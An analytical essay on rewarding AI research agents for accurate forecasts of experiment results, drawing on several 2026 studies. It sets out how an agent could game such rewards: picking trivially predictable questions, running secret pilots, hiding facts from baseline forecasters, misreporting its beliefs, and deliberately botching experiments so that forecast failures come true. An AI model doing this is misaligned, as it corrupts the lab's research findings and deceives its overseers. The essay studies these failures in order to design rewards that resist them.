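Opus's R² of 0.49 is high enough to help choose experiments. If predictions and outcomes follow a normal distribution, the idea a model ranks highest beats the average idea, on average, by √R² times as much as the best idea does. For Opus, that is about 70% as much. But accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, and Astra ranged from 0.81 down to 0.02.

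More reasoning helped the three strongest models but made little difference to the two weakest. Opus rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

These figures may overstate how well the models forecast research, because in half of the cases Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score. The proposals had to be plausible, and many had the opposite of the intended effect, but a mix of attempted improvements and attempted damage is still easier to sort than a set of attempted improvements alone. A research agent usually has to choose among ideas that all look promising, as in the gym megastudy, where outside judges could not predict which ideas would work best.

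Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favoured their own ideas. They measured how optimistic each model was about an idea, relative to the other four models and to its own usual level. Models were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas (interval −0.06 to 0.08). The models made these predictions from a written prompt, so the test would detect a model that favours its own style of idea, but might miss an agent that has become biased towards its own reasoning after hours of developing an idea.

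Which model implemented an idea also mattered little. When Fable and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 ideas, and identical for 25 of those. The exceptions were mostly failed runs and vague ideas, such as adding unspecified extra data. This is encouraging for using separate executors, provided that the proposer writes a precise plan.

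Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the same experiment can give a different score each time it is run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated this unavoidable error in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how efficiently models choose experiments. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four research problems, given each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same attempt. They then divided each prediction error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next.

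Predicting that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.608 on this scale, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn also reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. From the spread, they calculated that even a forecaster who knew the true average score would have an error of about 0.211. The best models' errors are about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211. The lowest achievable error is somewhat higher than 0.211, because the reruns didn't cover differences in how an agent might implement the same description.

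Results are less favourable for experiments outside computing. *SciPredict* (April 2026), a benchmark of experiments in the natural sciences, reports "fundamental gaps" in leading models' accuracy and calibration, though it tested earlier models than the autumn studies did.

### What past results add

Models forecast much better when they can read the results of similar experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records from nine settings, ranging from training small language models to speeding up a finished one. Each record describes a change to a standard recipe and the resulting gain or loss.

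Claude Opus 5 gave the median gain it expected from each new change, first without any records and then with records from the same setting. Averaged over five settings, the records raised the correlation between its ranking of the changes and the true ranking from 0.51 to 0.77. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The records improved forecasts more than a better model or more reasoning did. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the weakest with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). Giving Opus 5 the records at low reasoning effort raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.89, while increasing its effort to maximum without them raised it only to 0.65.

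Simple statistical methods predicted results less accurately from the same records. One method, which based each prediction on the most similar past experiments, had an average correlation of about 0.56 across the five settings. It did particularly badly when the records came from other settings. For example, variants of a training method called Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so the statistical method predicted a gain for a Muon variant in the Nanochat system. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the decline almost exactly (−0.035 against an actual −0.036) without seeing any records.

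This is better evidence of understanding than a good average score, because the model had to account for what the system already contained, but it is only one example. Across five language-model training settings, records from the other settings raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, so at least some of what the model learned transferred between settings.

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Smith built an agent that imitated the scientific method while writing programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. Before each attempt, the agent wrote down a hypothesis and a range for the score it expected. Afterwards it had to compare the result with its prediction, and it carried notes forward to the next attempt. Smith ran ten versions of the agent ten times each, and most versions lacked some part of this procedure.

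Five versions of the procedure kept the prediction step. The score fell inside the predicted range in 49% of attempts with the full procedure, and in 32% to 61% with the other four versions. In four of the five versions, most misses fell below the range. The agents' calibration never improved during a run, although they could see their earlier predictions and results.

Smith does not state how often the ranges were supposed to contain the score, so the hit rates alone can't establish overconfidence. Hit rates of 49% to 61% would be about right for ranges meant to contain half of the results, but far too low for 90% ranges. The direction of the misses is stronger evidence, because scores should fall above and below an unbiased range about equally often. An interval score would have avoided the ambiguity, because it requires the agent to know the intended coverage.

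The version that skipped comparing predictions with results had the lowest hit rate, 32%. The comparison may have made the agent's ranges somewhat wider or more realistic, even if it did not lead to steady improvement.

Removing the prediction step did not measurably lower scores. The best programs from the version without it scored 0.848 on average, against 0.803 for the full procedure. With ten runs of each, Smith could reliably detect only differences of 0.063 or more, so the apparent improvement may be luck. That version also dropped a second written exercise, called "blockers", so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the predictions. The full procedure also did worse than taking the best of 15 independent attempts, while processing seven to eight times as much text.

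Smith concluded that, to forecast well, agents need more than information about the problem, a history of their predictions and a request. Wang and colleagues' result suggests otherwise, but the two studies gave their agents very different histories. Wang and colleagues' agent, Opus 5, read between 34 and 536 records of systematic experiments in each setting. Smith's agent, the weaker GLM-4.7, had only its own short and somewhat haphazard record. The studies also measured different outcomes, and an agent can get better at ranking changes while its predicted ranges remain too optimistic.

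There is also weak evidence that predictions help a stronger agent. Jaffe and Sherburn forced Claude Opus 5.0 to think for much longer between experiments, and noticed that it often began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. It then needed 1.38 times less computing time to reach a given score. However, the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1 (no improvement), and the agent also read much more literature, so the predictions may not have helped.

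### Why the studies disagree about overconfidence

The starkest example of overconfidence comes from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents how likely they were to succeed before, during and after attempting a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. At that success rate, always predicting 77% would give a Brier loss of 0.47, nearly twice the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

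Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates made before an attempt tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates from an ordinary review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Estimates were best calibrated when the agent was told to look for bugs.

In Kanke's study, by contrast, four of the models gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. Bansal and colleagues report that all five of their models underestimated large changes. Some of this disagreement is real, and some comes from how the studies measure confidence.

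Kanke's pattern follows the event rates closely. The four models that forecast too high are the four whose events occurred least often, from 20% to 38% of the time. The two that forecast too low had rates of 48% and 55%. This is what one would see if all six models kept their forecasts within a similar range and did not adjust enough for how strict their own thresholds were. Astra would then look overconfident, and Fable underconfident, without any difference in temperament. (Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models hedge towards 50% on yes-or-no questions, which would have a similar effect.)

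Agents' apparent underestimation of large changes is partly a matter of arithmetic, since even the best forecast from incomplete information can show it. Suppose the effect of a change is the sum of two independent parts, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a forecaster can see only the first. Its best prediction is the value of that part. Whenever the actual change is +2, the forecaster will have predicted +1, which is half the true size. But across all the cases where it predicts +1, the actual change is equally likely to be 0 or +2 and averages +1, so its predictions are not too small given what it knows.

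This imaginary forecaster has an R² of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5. If predictions are the right size on average, the slope of predictions against outcomes equals R². Claude Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61 and an R² of 0.49, so its predictions were somewhat too large. Dividing R² by the slope shows that when Opus predicted a change of 1, the actual change averaged about 0.8. The same calculation gives roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models. So I think the models in this study mildly exaggerated changes in both directions, rather than understated them.

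How well an agent forecasts also depends on what it is forecasting. Kaddour and colleagues asked about the agent's own competence, and Smith's agent predicted the score of a program it was about to write. To forecast well, both agents would have to foresee their own mistakes. Kanke's agents forecast work that a separate, capable executor would do, and Bansal and colleagues' models could read the finished code change, which removes much of the uncertainty about mistakes.

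Selection probably adds to the optimism in Smith's study. The agent chose each change because it expected an improvement, so it was more likely to pick changes whose benefits it had overestimated. The same may be true of clinical investigators' forecasts. Bansal and colleagues deliberately included changes meant to make results worse, so their study was less exposed to this bias.

Kanke's results are the most relevant to the proposed reward, and they don't support using the same correction for every agent. Lowering every forecast by 10 points, for example, would improve GPT-6 Astra's forecasts but worsen Claude Fable 5.1's. A lab would need to correct each agent's forecasts based on that agent's record, and redo the correction when the agent changes how it sets thresholds.

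### Forecasts without payment

None of these agents was rewarded for forecasting accurately. Kanke's instructions asked for a probability and a short reason but didn't mention a score. Smith's system kept or rejected programs according to their benchmark score, regardless of what the agent had predicted. Bansal and colleagues, Jaffe and Sherburn, and Wang and colleagues prompted existing models and calculated the errors afterwards. Both *SciPredict* and Kaddour and colleagues describe evaluating or eliciting predictions, not training models to make them.

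Their results are therefore a baseline that training on forecast scores could improve considerably. The kind of miscalibration Kanke found is easy to correct in principle. It is less clear whether training could also improve discrimination, but the gain from past records suggests that models could still learn more about experiments.

The agents were also not rewarded for their forecasts, so they had no reason to game the score. Near-certain events would have earned the highest forecast reward, but Kanke's agents chose events that occurred 37% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol adopted their strict tests when no reward was at stake. Nobody knows whether they would set the same tests, or far stricter ones that were certain to fail, if their reward depended on the forecast.

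Smith doubts that scoring the agents' predictions would fix their calibration. Smith thinks it would give them a second proxy to optimise, and that better predictions might not lead to better programs. Smith bases this warning on what happened with the first proxy, the benchmark score that guided the search. In one run, that score kept rising until it passed 1, while the program's performance on real DNA rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699.

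This is an argument by analogy, since Smith didn't score any agent on its predictions. It also assumes that the lab wants good programs and would value predictions only as a means to them. A lab that wants to know what works could use accurate forecasts even if they didn't lead to better programs. But in Smith's set-up, an agent rewarded only for its predictions could forecast accurately without improving its program, by resubmitting the previous one unchanged and predicting the score it already had.

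## Choosing questions with easy answers

An agent can earn nearly the full forecast reward by resubmitting an unchanged program and predicting its old score. It doesn't have to lie or tamper with the result, because it has picked a question whose answer it already knows. Any agent that picks its own questions can do this, and the plain Brier reward favours doing so.

### How strong the pull is

An honest agent's expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for an event with a 0.6 chance and 0.0099 for one with a 0.99 chance. With a reward of one minus the loss, the agent expects 0.76 from the uncertain experiment and 0.99 from the near-certain one, even though the lab would learn far more from the uncertain one.

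*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows how this affects public forecasting websites, where users choose which questions to answer. A forecaster whose average loss is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. The agents in Kanke's study had an average loss of 0.192. To improve on that average, an agent should avoid any experiment with a 26% to 74% chance of producing the registered event. A forecast between 44% and 56% will worsen its average whatever happens, because either outcome gives a loss above 0.192.

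The agent's incentives also depend on how the lab combines the scores. If the lab adds up rewards instead of averaging them, each extra event adds at least 0.75 to an honest agent's expected total, so the agent gains by registering as many easy events as it can. If the lab instead subtracts the total loss from the agent's reward, the agent does best by forecasting nothing.

### Repeats, thresholds and fragments

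The most direct way to choose a question with an easy answer is to repeat a known result. Kanke's agents already stayed close to the source papers, even without a reward. Reviewers classed 24% of the experiments as checks of a claim in the source paper and only 5% as opening a new direction. About 44% matched follow-ups that models had listed after reading only the paper. One of the papers presented a faster way of generating text and included an argument that the method was correct. The single researchers and teams built on the four larger models, eight in all, each wrote the same check of that argument first.

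An obvious experiment can still have an uncertain result, and checking a new paper's claims is useful work. So these figures aren't evidence that the agents chose their experiments to get easy scores. But a reward for predictability would probably lead them to choose even more experiments of these kinds.

An agent can also make a good experiment easy to forecast by changing the threshold in the question. Suppose it expects removing duplicate documents to raise accuracy by 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The event "accuracy rises by at least 1 point" then has a 31% chance, and the agent expects a reward of 0.79. If it instead registers a rise of at least 3 points, the chance is 0.6% and the expected reward is 0.994. The expected reward is also 0.994 for "accuracy does not fall by more than 2 points", which is almost certain to occur. The experiment and the agent's knowledge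 are the same in all three cases.

Choosing easy questions is hard to police, because strict thresholds are often good practice and there is no clear point at which a strict threshold becomes one that has almost no chance of being met. An agent could earn 0.84 on GPT-6 Astra's demanding tests by forecasting their 20% event rate every time, while forecasting the event rate for Claude Opus 5.5's events would earn 0.75. The reward would therefore favour Astra's habits even if no agent tried to game it.

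An agent can still gain by choosing easy questions when it has to forecast a number instead of whether a result will pass a threshold. Under the continuous ranked probability score, an honest agent with a normal forecast expects a loss of 0.56 times the forecast's standard deviation, so it would do best by studying quantities that barely vary.

Finally, the agent can split a study into many small questions. A real question about an event with a 0.7 chance has an expected loss of 0.21. If the agent adds nine trivial events, each with a 0.99 chance, its average expected loss falls to 0.03. Kanke's limit of one event per experiment and five experiments per paper prevents this padding, although an agent could still choose five trivial experiments.

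### Private pilots

An agent that can run code could run the experiment privately and see the result before sealing its forecast. In 403 of the 407 cases where the executor had obtained its own result, Kanke's rerun agreed with it on whether the registered event had occurred. An agent that had seen the executor's result could therefore have sealed a forecast of 0.99 or 0.01 each time and earned an average of about 0.99, compared with the 0.808 that Kanke's agents would have earned without running anything.

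Good researchers often run pilots, because a small trial exposes bugs and shows whether a larger run is worth the money. A lab should want its agents to forecast from the best evidence they can get without running the full experiment. Whether a forecast made after a pilot deserves a reward depends on how much the pilot leaves uncertain. An agent that tests the removal of duplicates on a tiny model and then forecasts the effect on a model a hundred times larger has to judge whether the effect will survive the change of scale, which is a skill worth rewarding. But if the agent trains the large model, reads off the accuracy and then registers a forecast of that accuracy, it is only reporting a result it already has.

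The problem is worse if agents can run pilots in secret, because an agent could run twenty and register only the five with clear answers. Its forecasting record would look excellent but omit the fifteen unclear cases, which may have been more interesting. A lab can counter this by logging every run and requiring a sealed forecast both before and after the pilot. The difference between the two scores then measures how much the agent learned from the pilot.

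The lab can also deduct from the reward for computing time. Before a pilot, an honest agent with a forecast of p expects a reward of 1 − p(1 − p). The maximum reward is 1, so a pilot can add at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25. If the lab deducts 0.25 for computing time equal to a full run, and each run settles only one event, the agent never gains by running the whole experiment in private. A pilot that used a tenth of that computing time would lose the agent 0.025. It would be worthwhile if, for example, it moved a forecast of 0.4 to either 0.7 or 0.1, which raises the expected reward by 0.09 before the deduction.

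### The dark room and the noisy television

Theorists of the brain have argued for years about a similar problem. The free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to minimise surprise, meaning the improbability of what they sense. Critics reply that such a creature should walk into a dark room and stay there, where nothing would surprise it. *Active Inference*, a review of a book on the principle, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of this objection.

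The usual answer, given in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise depends on a creature's model of the world. Evolution and experience have led animals to expect certain things, such as not being hungry or thirsty. Most would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room, so they avoid it. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* accepts this answer but rejects another, that creatures leave the room because they optimistically expect something better outside. By the same reasoning, a creature that sought out the dark would also be acting on optimism, since it would expect to find its usual state there.

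Hunger gives an animal a reason to leave a dark room, but the Brier loss gives an agent no similar reason to move on from easy questions. An agent that commits to a forecast of 0.99 for each of a hundred dull events, and is right about 99 of them, is perfectly calibrated. Any incentive to choose harder questions has to come from another part of the reward.

Rewarding surprise leads to the opposite failure, known as the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent that seeks unpredictable sights may end up watching static. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an exact example. A machine has a display and an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off, or play with the display, which shows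 random digits and colours. The agent already knows the odds of each digit and colour, so watching them teaches it nothing.

Viteri and colleagues worked out which choice earns the most under several rewards. A reward for the improbability of each observation always leads the agent to skip the inspection and watch the display. A reward for rarely seen observations does the same if the agent's run is at least 64 steps long. For a research agent, the equivalent of the display would be an event such as "the last digit of the accuracy is even", which keeps the expected Brier loss at 0.25 however much the agent learns.

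### Scoring against a baseline

An uncertain experiment is worth forecasting only if study can reduce the uncertainty. One way to measure this is to have a baseline forecaster give its own probability q for the same event, and to reward the agent for the improvement:

reward = (q − x)² − (p − x)²

This is the bet that Hofstee and Nevels described in 1980, with the baseline forecaster as the opponent. The rule remains strictly proper as long as the agent can't influence q, because the agent's report appears only in the second term. If the agent's p is the true probability, then

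baseline's expected loss = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)

agent's expected loss = p(1 − p)

expected gain = (p − q)²

The unavoidable uncertainty, p(1 − p), cancels. A coin flip earns nothing because both forecasters say 0.5, and a well-known result earns nothing because the baseline forecaster knows it too. With the log score, the expected gain is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

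| Agent's p | Baseline's q | Expected plain reward | Expected Brier gain | Expected log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

A fixed baseline of 0.5 does not discourage easy questions. Its loss is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting it lowers every reward by the same amount and near-certain events stay as attractive as before. A constant baseline set at the base rate doesn't solve the problem either. Against 37%, the share of Kanke's events that occurred, an agent that correctly gives an event a 0.99 chance earns 0.38 on average. The baseline therefore has to come from a forecaster that reads each question. If that forecaster gives the same event a 0.97 chance, the agent earns 0.0004 on average, a twenty-fifth of what it earns for correctly moving a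 forecast from 0.5 to 0.6. Under the log score, the near-certain event still earns almost half as much as the other, so the Brier loss seems the better choice for this purpose.

The baseline also changes the agent's stake in the outcome, from 2p − 1 to 2(p − q). An agent that seals a forecast of p = 0.99 against a baseline of q = 0.97 has a stake of 0.04 instead of 0.98. An agent that agrees with the baseline has no stake, but also no expected reward.

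Any bonus for difficulty has to use a measure of difficulty that comes from somebody other than the agent. A bonus calculated from the agent's own forecast p, such as p(1 − p), might be simpler and would exactly offset the lower expected reward for uncertain questions, but it would also reward lying. An agent that believed the probability was 0.7 would maximize its expected reward by sealing a forecast of 0.6, which makes the question look harder.

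The average gains are small compared with the random variation in outcomes. When the agent correctly gives a probability of 0.6 and the baseline is 0.5, the agent gains 0.09 if the event occurs and loses 0.11 if it doesn't. By the earlier formula for detecting misreports, the average gain of 0.01 would reach two standard errors after 384 such experiments.

The choice of baseline can decide whether the agent earns any reward. Kanke's agents would have earned an average of 0.048 per experiment against the base rate, 0.006 against a fresh copy of the same model, and −0.013 against the average forecast of all six models. A strong baseline is meant to leave little reward for ordinary competence, but early in training an agent might find almost nothing that earns reward.

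*Predictive Credit* applies a similar comparison to explanations. It measures how much an agent's explanation improves forecasts of an experiment's result. Since the forecasts with and without the explanation are about the same experiment, the explanation gets no credit for the question being easy.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

Hanson's market scoring rule, the formula used in the replication markets, extends the comparison to any number of forecasters by scoring each one against the forecast they replace.

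Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, a statistical model moves it to 0.7, and the agent then moves it to 0.9. With the Brier loss, if the event occurs, the model earns 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 and the agent earns 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If it doesn't, the model loses 0.24 and the agent loses 0.32.

The scores in between cancel out, so the total reward is the difference between the final forecast's score and the starting forecast's score. Here the total is 0.24, and with a starting forecast of 0.5 it can't exceed 0.25, however many forecasters take part. Hanson (2007) therefore writes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that groups cost no more than individuals. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson explains that the mechanism is an ordinary scoring rule with one forecaster and an automated market maker with many.

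The logarithmic version also lets an agent bet that removing duplicates will help a large model if it helps a small one, without changing the market's probability that it helps the small one. Hanson showed that only logarithmic rules have this property. Such a rule would suit a research programme in which one result determines whether the next experiment makes sense.

A lab should let its own forecasters that take little compute move first and the research agent last, so that the agent earns only for what they missed. If the agent moved first on a near-certain event that opens at 0.5, it would earn about 0.24 for an easy forecast. The agent should also move only once, because a forecaster that can return later may gain by misleading the others and then correcting the probability.

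### Beating the baseline without learning anything

The expected gain of (p − q)² grows with the baseline's error, and the simplest way for a research agent to increase that error is to withhold information. For example, the agent might notice that the publisher of its text collection already removed the duplicates, and so put the chance of a rise in accuracy at 0.01. A baseline forecaster that sees only the plan might put it at 0.4, which gives the agent an expected gain of 0.15. If the plan mentioned that the duplicates had already been removed, the baseline might forecast 0.02, and the expected gain would fall to 0.0001.

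People respond to this incentive. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on the website Metaculus commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and some on around 1%. One top-ten forecaster said they had commented less over time because it was better for them not to share. Sempere and Lawsen also describe a more active deception on PredictIt, a political betting site. In 2017 an unknown polling firm released a survey that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. The price of a contract on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who investigated suspected that the pollsters mainly wanted to cause mischief, but also hoped to profit from bets.

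If the baseline forecaster sees everything the agent has read, run and written down, it will often reach the same probability, and the agent will earn nothing for what it found out. A reasonable compromise would give the baseline forecaster the public literature, some search time of its own and a plan that an outsider has checked for omissions. Kanke's requirement that a plan be complete enough for a separate executor discourages omissions, because an agent that leaves out details risks a botched run. But the executor doesn't always need the fact that makes a result predictable, so the plan could still omit it.

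An agent can also look for questions that the baseline forecaster reliably gets wrong. In Kanke's comparisons, GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, had a Brier loss of 0.193 when forecasting GPT-6 Astra's experiments, compared with 0.120 for Astra itself. With Luna as the baseline, Astra would have earned a reward of 0.073 per experiment. An agent that forecast 20% every time, knowing only that Astra's events rarely occur, would have earned 0.033, nearly half as much.

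Finding such a blind spot is useful once, but the agent could then register the same kind of event hundreds of times and be rewarded each time. The lab can reduce this by updating the baseline forecaster as results come in, so that the agent stops getting reward for a pattern once the baseline has learned it. Trivia is harder to deal with. An agent that wrote the code may predict better than anybody whether a log file will exceed 10,000 lines, but a gain over the baseline doesn't show that anyone cares about the answer.

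Sempere and Lawsen prove that if the lab compares an agent with the average *score* of several forecasters, the agent can gain by copying their average *forecast*. If two forecasters say 0.3 and 0.7, their average loss is 0.29 whatever happens, but an agent that says 0.5 loses only 0.25. The lab should average the forecasts first and then score the result, so that copying gains exactly zero. It should also add up the gains over all questions rather than averaging them. If gains were averaged, an agent with a high average would lower it by correcting a small error, such as a baseline of 5% for something it knows won't happen, so it would do better to skip the question.

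### Letting somebody else set the questions

The most complete protection against forecasters choosing easy questions is to stop them from choosing. Sempere and Lawsen suggest making forecasters answer every question in a set, or scoring any question they skip as if they had given the crowd's forecast. An agent that has to forecast all of a lab's planned experiments can't raise its score by picking the easy ones.

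A research agent is supposed to come up with experiments, so the lab could let it propose them while another party sets the threshold for each result, for example at the baseline forecaster's median prediction. The baseline forecast is then 0.5, and the agent earns a reward only if it disagrees with the baseline forecaster about the size of the effect. This rules out thresholds that the result is sure to pass or miss, but it doesn't stop the agent from proposing experiments that nobody needs.

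To prevent agents from choosing questions with easy answers, somebody would have to judge the value of each proposal. People are slow at this, and models are unreliable. Kanke cites one study in which automated judges only partly reproduced experts' preferences between proposals, and another in which they did little better than chance. In Kanke's own study, the model judges ranked experiments largely in the order the agent had written them, and tended to favour obvious follow-ups.

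### Paying for learning progress

Another approach is to reward an agent for improving its forecasts. The lab scores an old and a new version of the agent on the same events and rewards the drop in loss. The agent gets no reward for the dark room or the noisy television, because it has nothing to learn from either. Viteri and colleagues discuss a related idea, compression progress, which rewards an agent when an update lets it describe its whole history more briefly.

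An agent rewarded for learning progress could exploit the reward if it controls both the "before" and "after" forecasts. If it believes an event has a 0.7 chance, it could say 0 now and 0.7 later, and expect to gain 0.49 for progress it never made. To prevent this, the lab needs to take the "before" forecast from a frozen earlier copy of the agent that was rewarded only for accuracy. Learning progress is then scored against that copy as a baseline. The lab also has to replace the copy regularly, or the agent will be able to earn reward for the same lesson indefinitely.

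Even without such tricks, progress is an imperfect guide to what to study. Viteri and colleagues give a two-button example in which an agent can make the most compression progress possible and still gather less evidence than it could have.

### Paying for surprising results

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, built AutoDiscovery, a system already in use that explores datasets without a research question from the user. It proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, and uses the result to choose what to examine next. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) guides this search by *Bayesian surprise*, the distance between a model's beliefs before and after it sees a result.

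In the original version, the system prompts a language model 30 times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, then shows it the result and prompts it another 30 times. If 12 of the first 30 answers and 27 of the second 30 are "true", the model's estimated belief rises from 0.41 to 0.65. The system counts this as a surprise because the estimate crossed 0.5. A tree search then returns more often to lines of inquiry that have produced surprises.

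On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, searching by Bayesian surprise found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering to assess hypotheses from four of the datasets. About 67% of the hypotheses found through Bayesian surprise surprised them too, compared with 11% when the search relied on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising.

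At least one finding has held up outside the original data. AutoDiscovery found more immune activity than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors had long thought provoked little immune response. Ai2 (2026) reports that a team with the hospital group Providence found the same pattern in a separate set of patients, and then found immune cells around the tumours in laboratory samples.

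Rewarding belief change avoids the noisy television problem, because the agent learns nothing about the hypothesis from a coin flip with known odds. But Viteri and colleagues show that some measures of belief change give a larger reward when evidence arrives in small pieces. If an experiment completely settles a belief of 0.5, the belief moves by 0.5. If a pilot first moves it to 0.8 or 0.2, and the experiment then settles it, the expected total movement is 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62, although the agent ends up knowing the same thing. If the movements are squared before they are added, the expected total is the same either way, since 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 = 0.5².

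In one example, an agent rewarded for the absolute size of each change in its beliefs prefers learning three facts one at a time to learning four facts of the same kind at once. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues switched AutoDiscovery's reward to an absolute measure, the change in the model's average belief. The system tests each hypothesis once, so it can't split a single test this way, but it might be rewarded more than once for testing a chain of closely related hypotheses.

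Using surprise to train an agent would be riskier than using it to guide a search. An agent that believed a hypothesis had a 0.9 chance of being true could claim to believe 0.2. If the experiment then showed whether the hypothesis was true, the agent's stated belief would move by an expected 0.74, compared with 0.18 for an honest report. AutoDiscovery avoids this problem because nobody trains the model on the surprises it reports.

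The search can still favor errors, because a bug or a statistical fluke can be as surprising as a discovery. Annotators judged 98% of 175 sampled experiments on one dataset to be faithful to their plans, so bugs seem uncommon there. Flukes are harder to rule out when a system tests 500 hypotheses on the same data and pursues the surprising ones. Agarwal and colleagues warn of spurious findings without human oversight, and the lobular cancer result is convincing mainly because the team checked it in patients whose data AutoDiscovery had not searched.

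## Making one's own prediction come true

Letting somebody else set the questions doesn't help much if the agent runs the experiment, because the agent can make an uncertain result predictable by how it does the work. Suppose removing duplicates has a 0.5 chance of raising accuracy by at least 1 point if the agent works carefully. An honest forecast of 0.5 then has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. But the agent could write sloppy code that misses most of the duplicates, which cuts the chance to 0.05. If it seals a forecast of 0.05, its expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, the sloppy code raises the agent's expected reward from 0.75 to about 0.95.

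The forecast of 0.05 is honest. Over many such experiments the event would occur 5% of the time, so the agent would be perfectly calibrated and have a very low loss. The lab would wrongly conclude that removing duplicates rarely helps.

An honest agent's expected reward is lowest when the event's probability q is 0.5, so an agent that can set q within some range does best at the end farthest from 0.5. The agent has this incentive before it seals a forecast. Once it has sealed a forecast of 0.5, its reward is the same whether or not the event happens, but it would have earned more by planning an experiment to fail and forecasting the failure.

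### Forecasting one's own actions

Oka and colleagues worked out what a proper scoring rule does to somebody who forecasts their own behaviour. The worker in their photography example values the photo differently depending on the weather:

| | Sunny (70% likely) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo by day | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Photo at night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Today the worker announces how likely each kind of photo is. Tomorrow the worker sees the weather, acts, and receives the value in the table plus a reward that depends on the announcement and the action. Oka and colleagues call an announcement *self-fulfilling* if it matches how often the worker's plan leads to each action and the worker still wants to follow the plan after seeing the weather. They prove that the best announcement is self-fulfilling for every such worker if and only if the reward is a strictly proper scoring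 rule.

The proof that a strictly proper rule is enough has two steps. First, suppose that in the worker's best combination of plan and announcement, the announcement did not match the plan's true probabilities. The worker could keep the plan and announce those probabilities instead, and a strictly proper rule would pay more on average, so the combination wasn't the best. Second, suppose that in some weather the worker would rather depart from the plan. A plan that included that departure would earn more in that weather and the same in any other, so again the original combination wasn't the best.

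Conversely, if a rule is not strictly proper, then for at least one true set of probabilities, some false announcement has an expected reward at least as high as the true one. Suppose a worker's preferences are so strong that the reward never changes what they do, and the weather makes their actions follow exactly those true probabilities. This worker loses nothing, in expectation, by announcing the false ones.

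The worker's original plan, to toss a coin in cloudy weather, fails the second condition, because the reward then favours going by day. The best plan is to go by day when it's cloudy too, and to announce 90%. Its total expected value is 13.33, compared with 12.92 for the coin toss. At its original size, the reward only settles a choice that the worker didn't care about. But when Oka and colleagues double the reward, the best plan is to go by day in any weather and announce it as certain. If it rains, the worker then takes a worthless photo by day instead of one worth 8 at night.

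For a research agent, the weather corresponds to whether the hypothesis is true, and the photo to the result the agent produces. If the forecast reward is large compared with the agent's other goals, the agent does best by producing the predicted result whether or not the hypothesis is true. The theorem guarantees an honest forecast of that result, so an agent can forecast honestly while steering the result toward its prediction.

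An agent can make its own predictions come true without planning to. Oka and colleagues find a good announcement by starting with any announcement, picking the best action for each kind of weather, announcing the resulting probabilities, and repeating until nothing changes. In their simulations, this procedure stopped after about two rounds on average and always reached more than 92% of the best possible value. Training might have a similar effect. If an agent that expects failure becomes slightly less careful, more of its experiments fail. It then learns to forecast failure with more confidence, which gives it more to gain from failing.

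### Why failure is easier to arrange

An agent would gain just as much by raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.95, but it usually can't. For accuracy to rise by a point, removing duplicates has to help, and a single mistake in the code, the training run or the test can hide the gain. Bacon and colleagues model a similar asymmetry, in which a worker can always take longer than the best possible time on a task, but never less.

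Careless work is also hard to prove. Every number in the report can be correct, and a bug the agent left in on purpose looks like any other bug.

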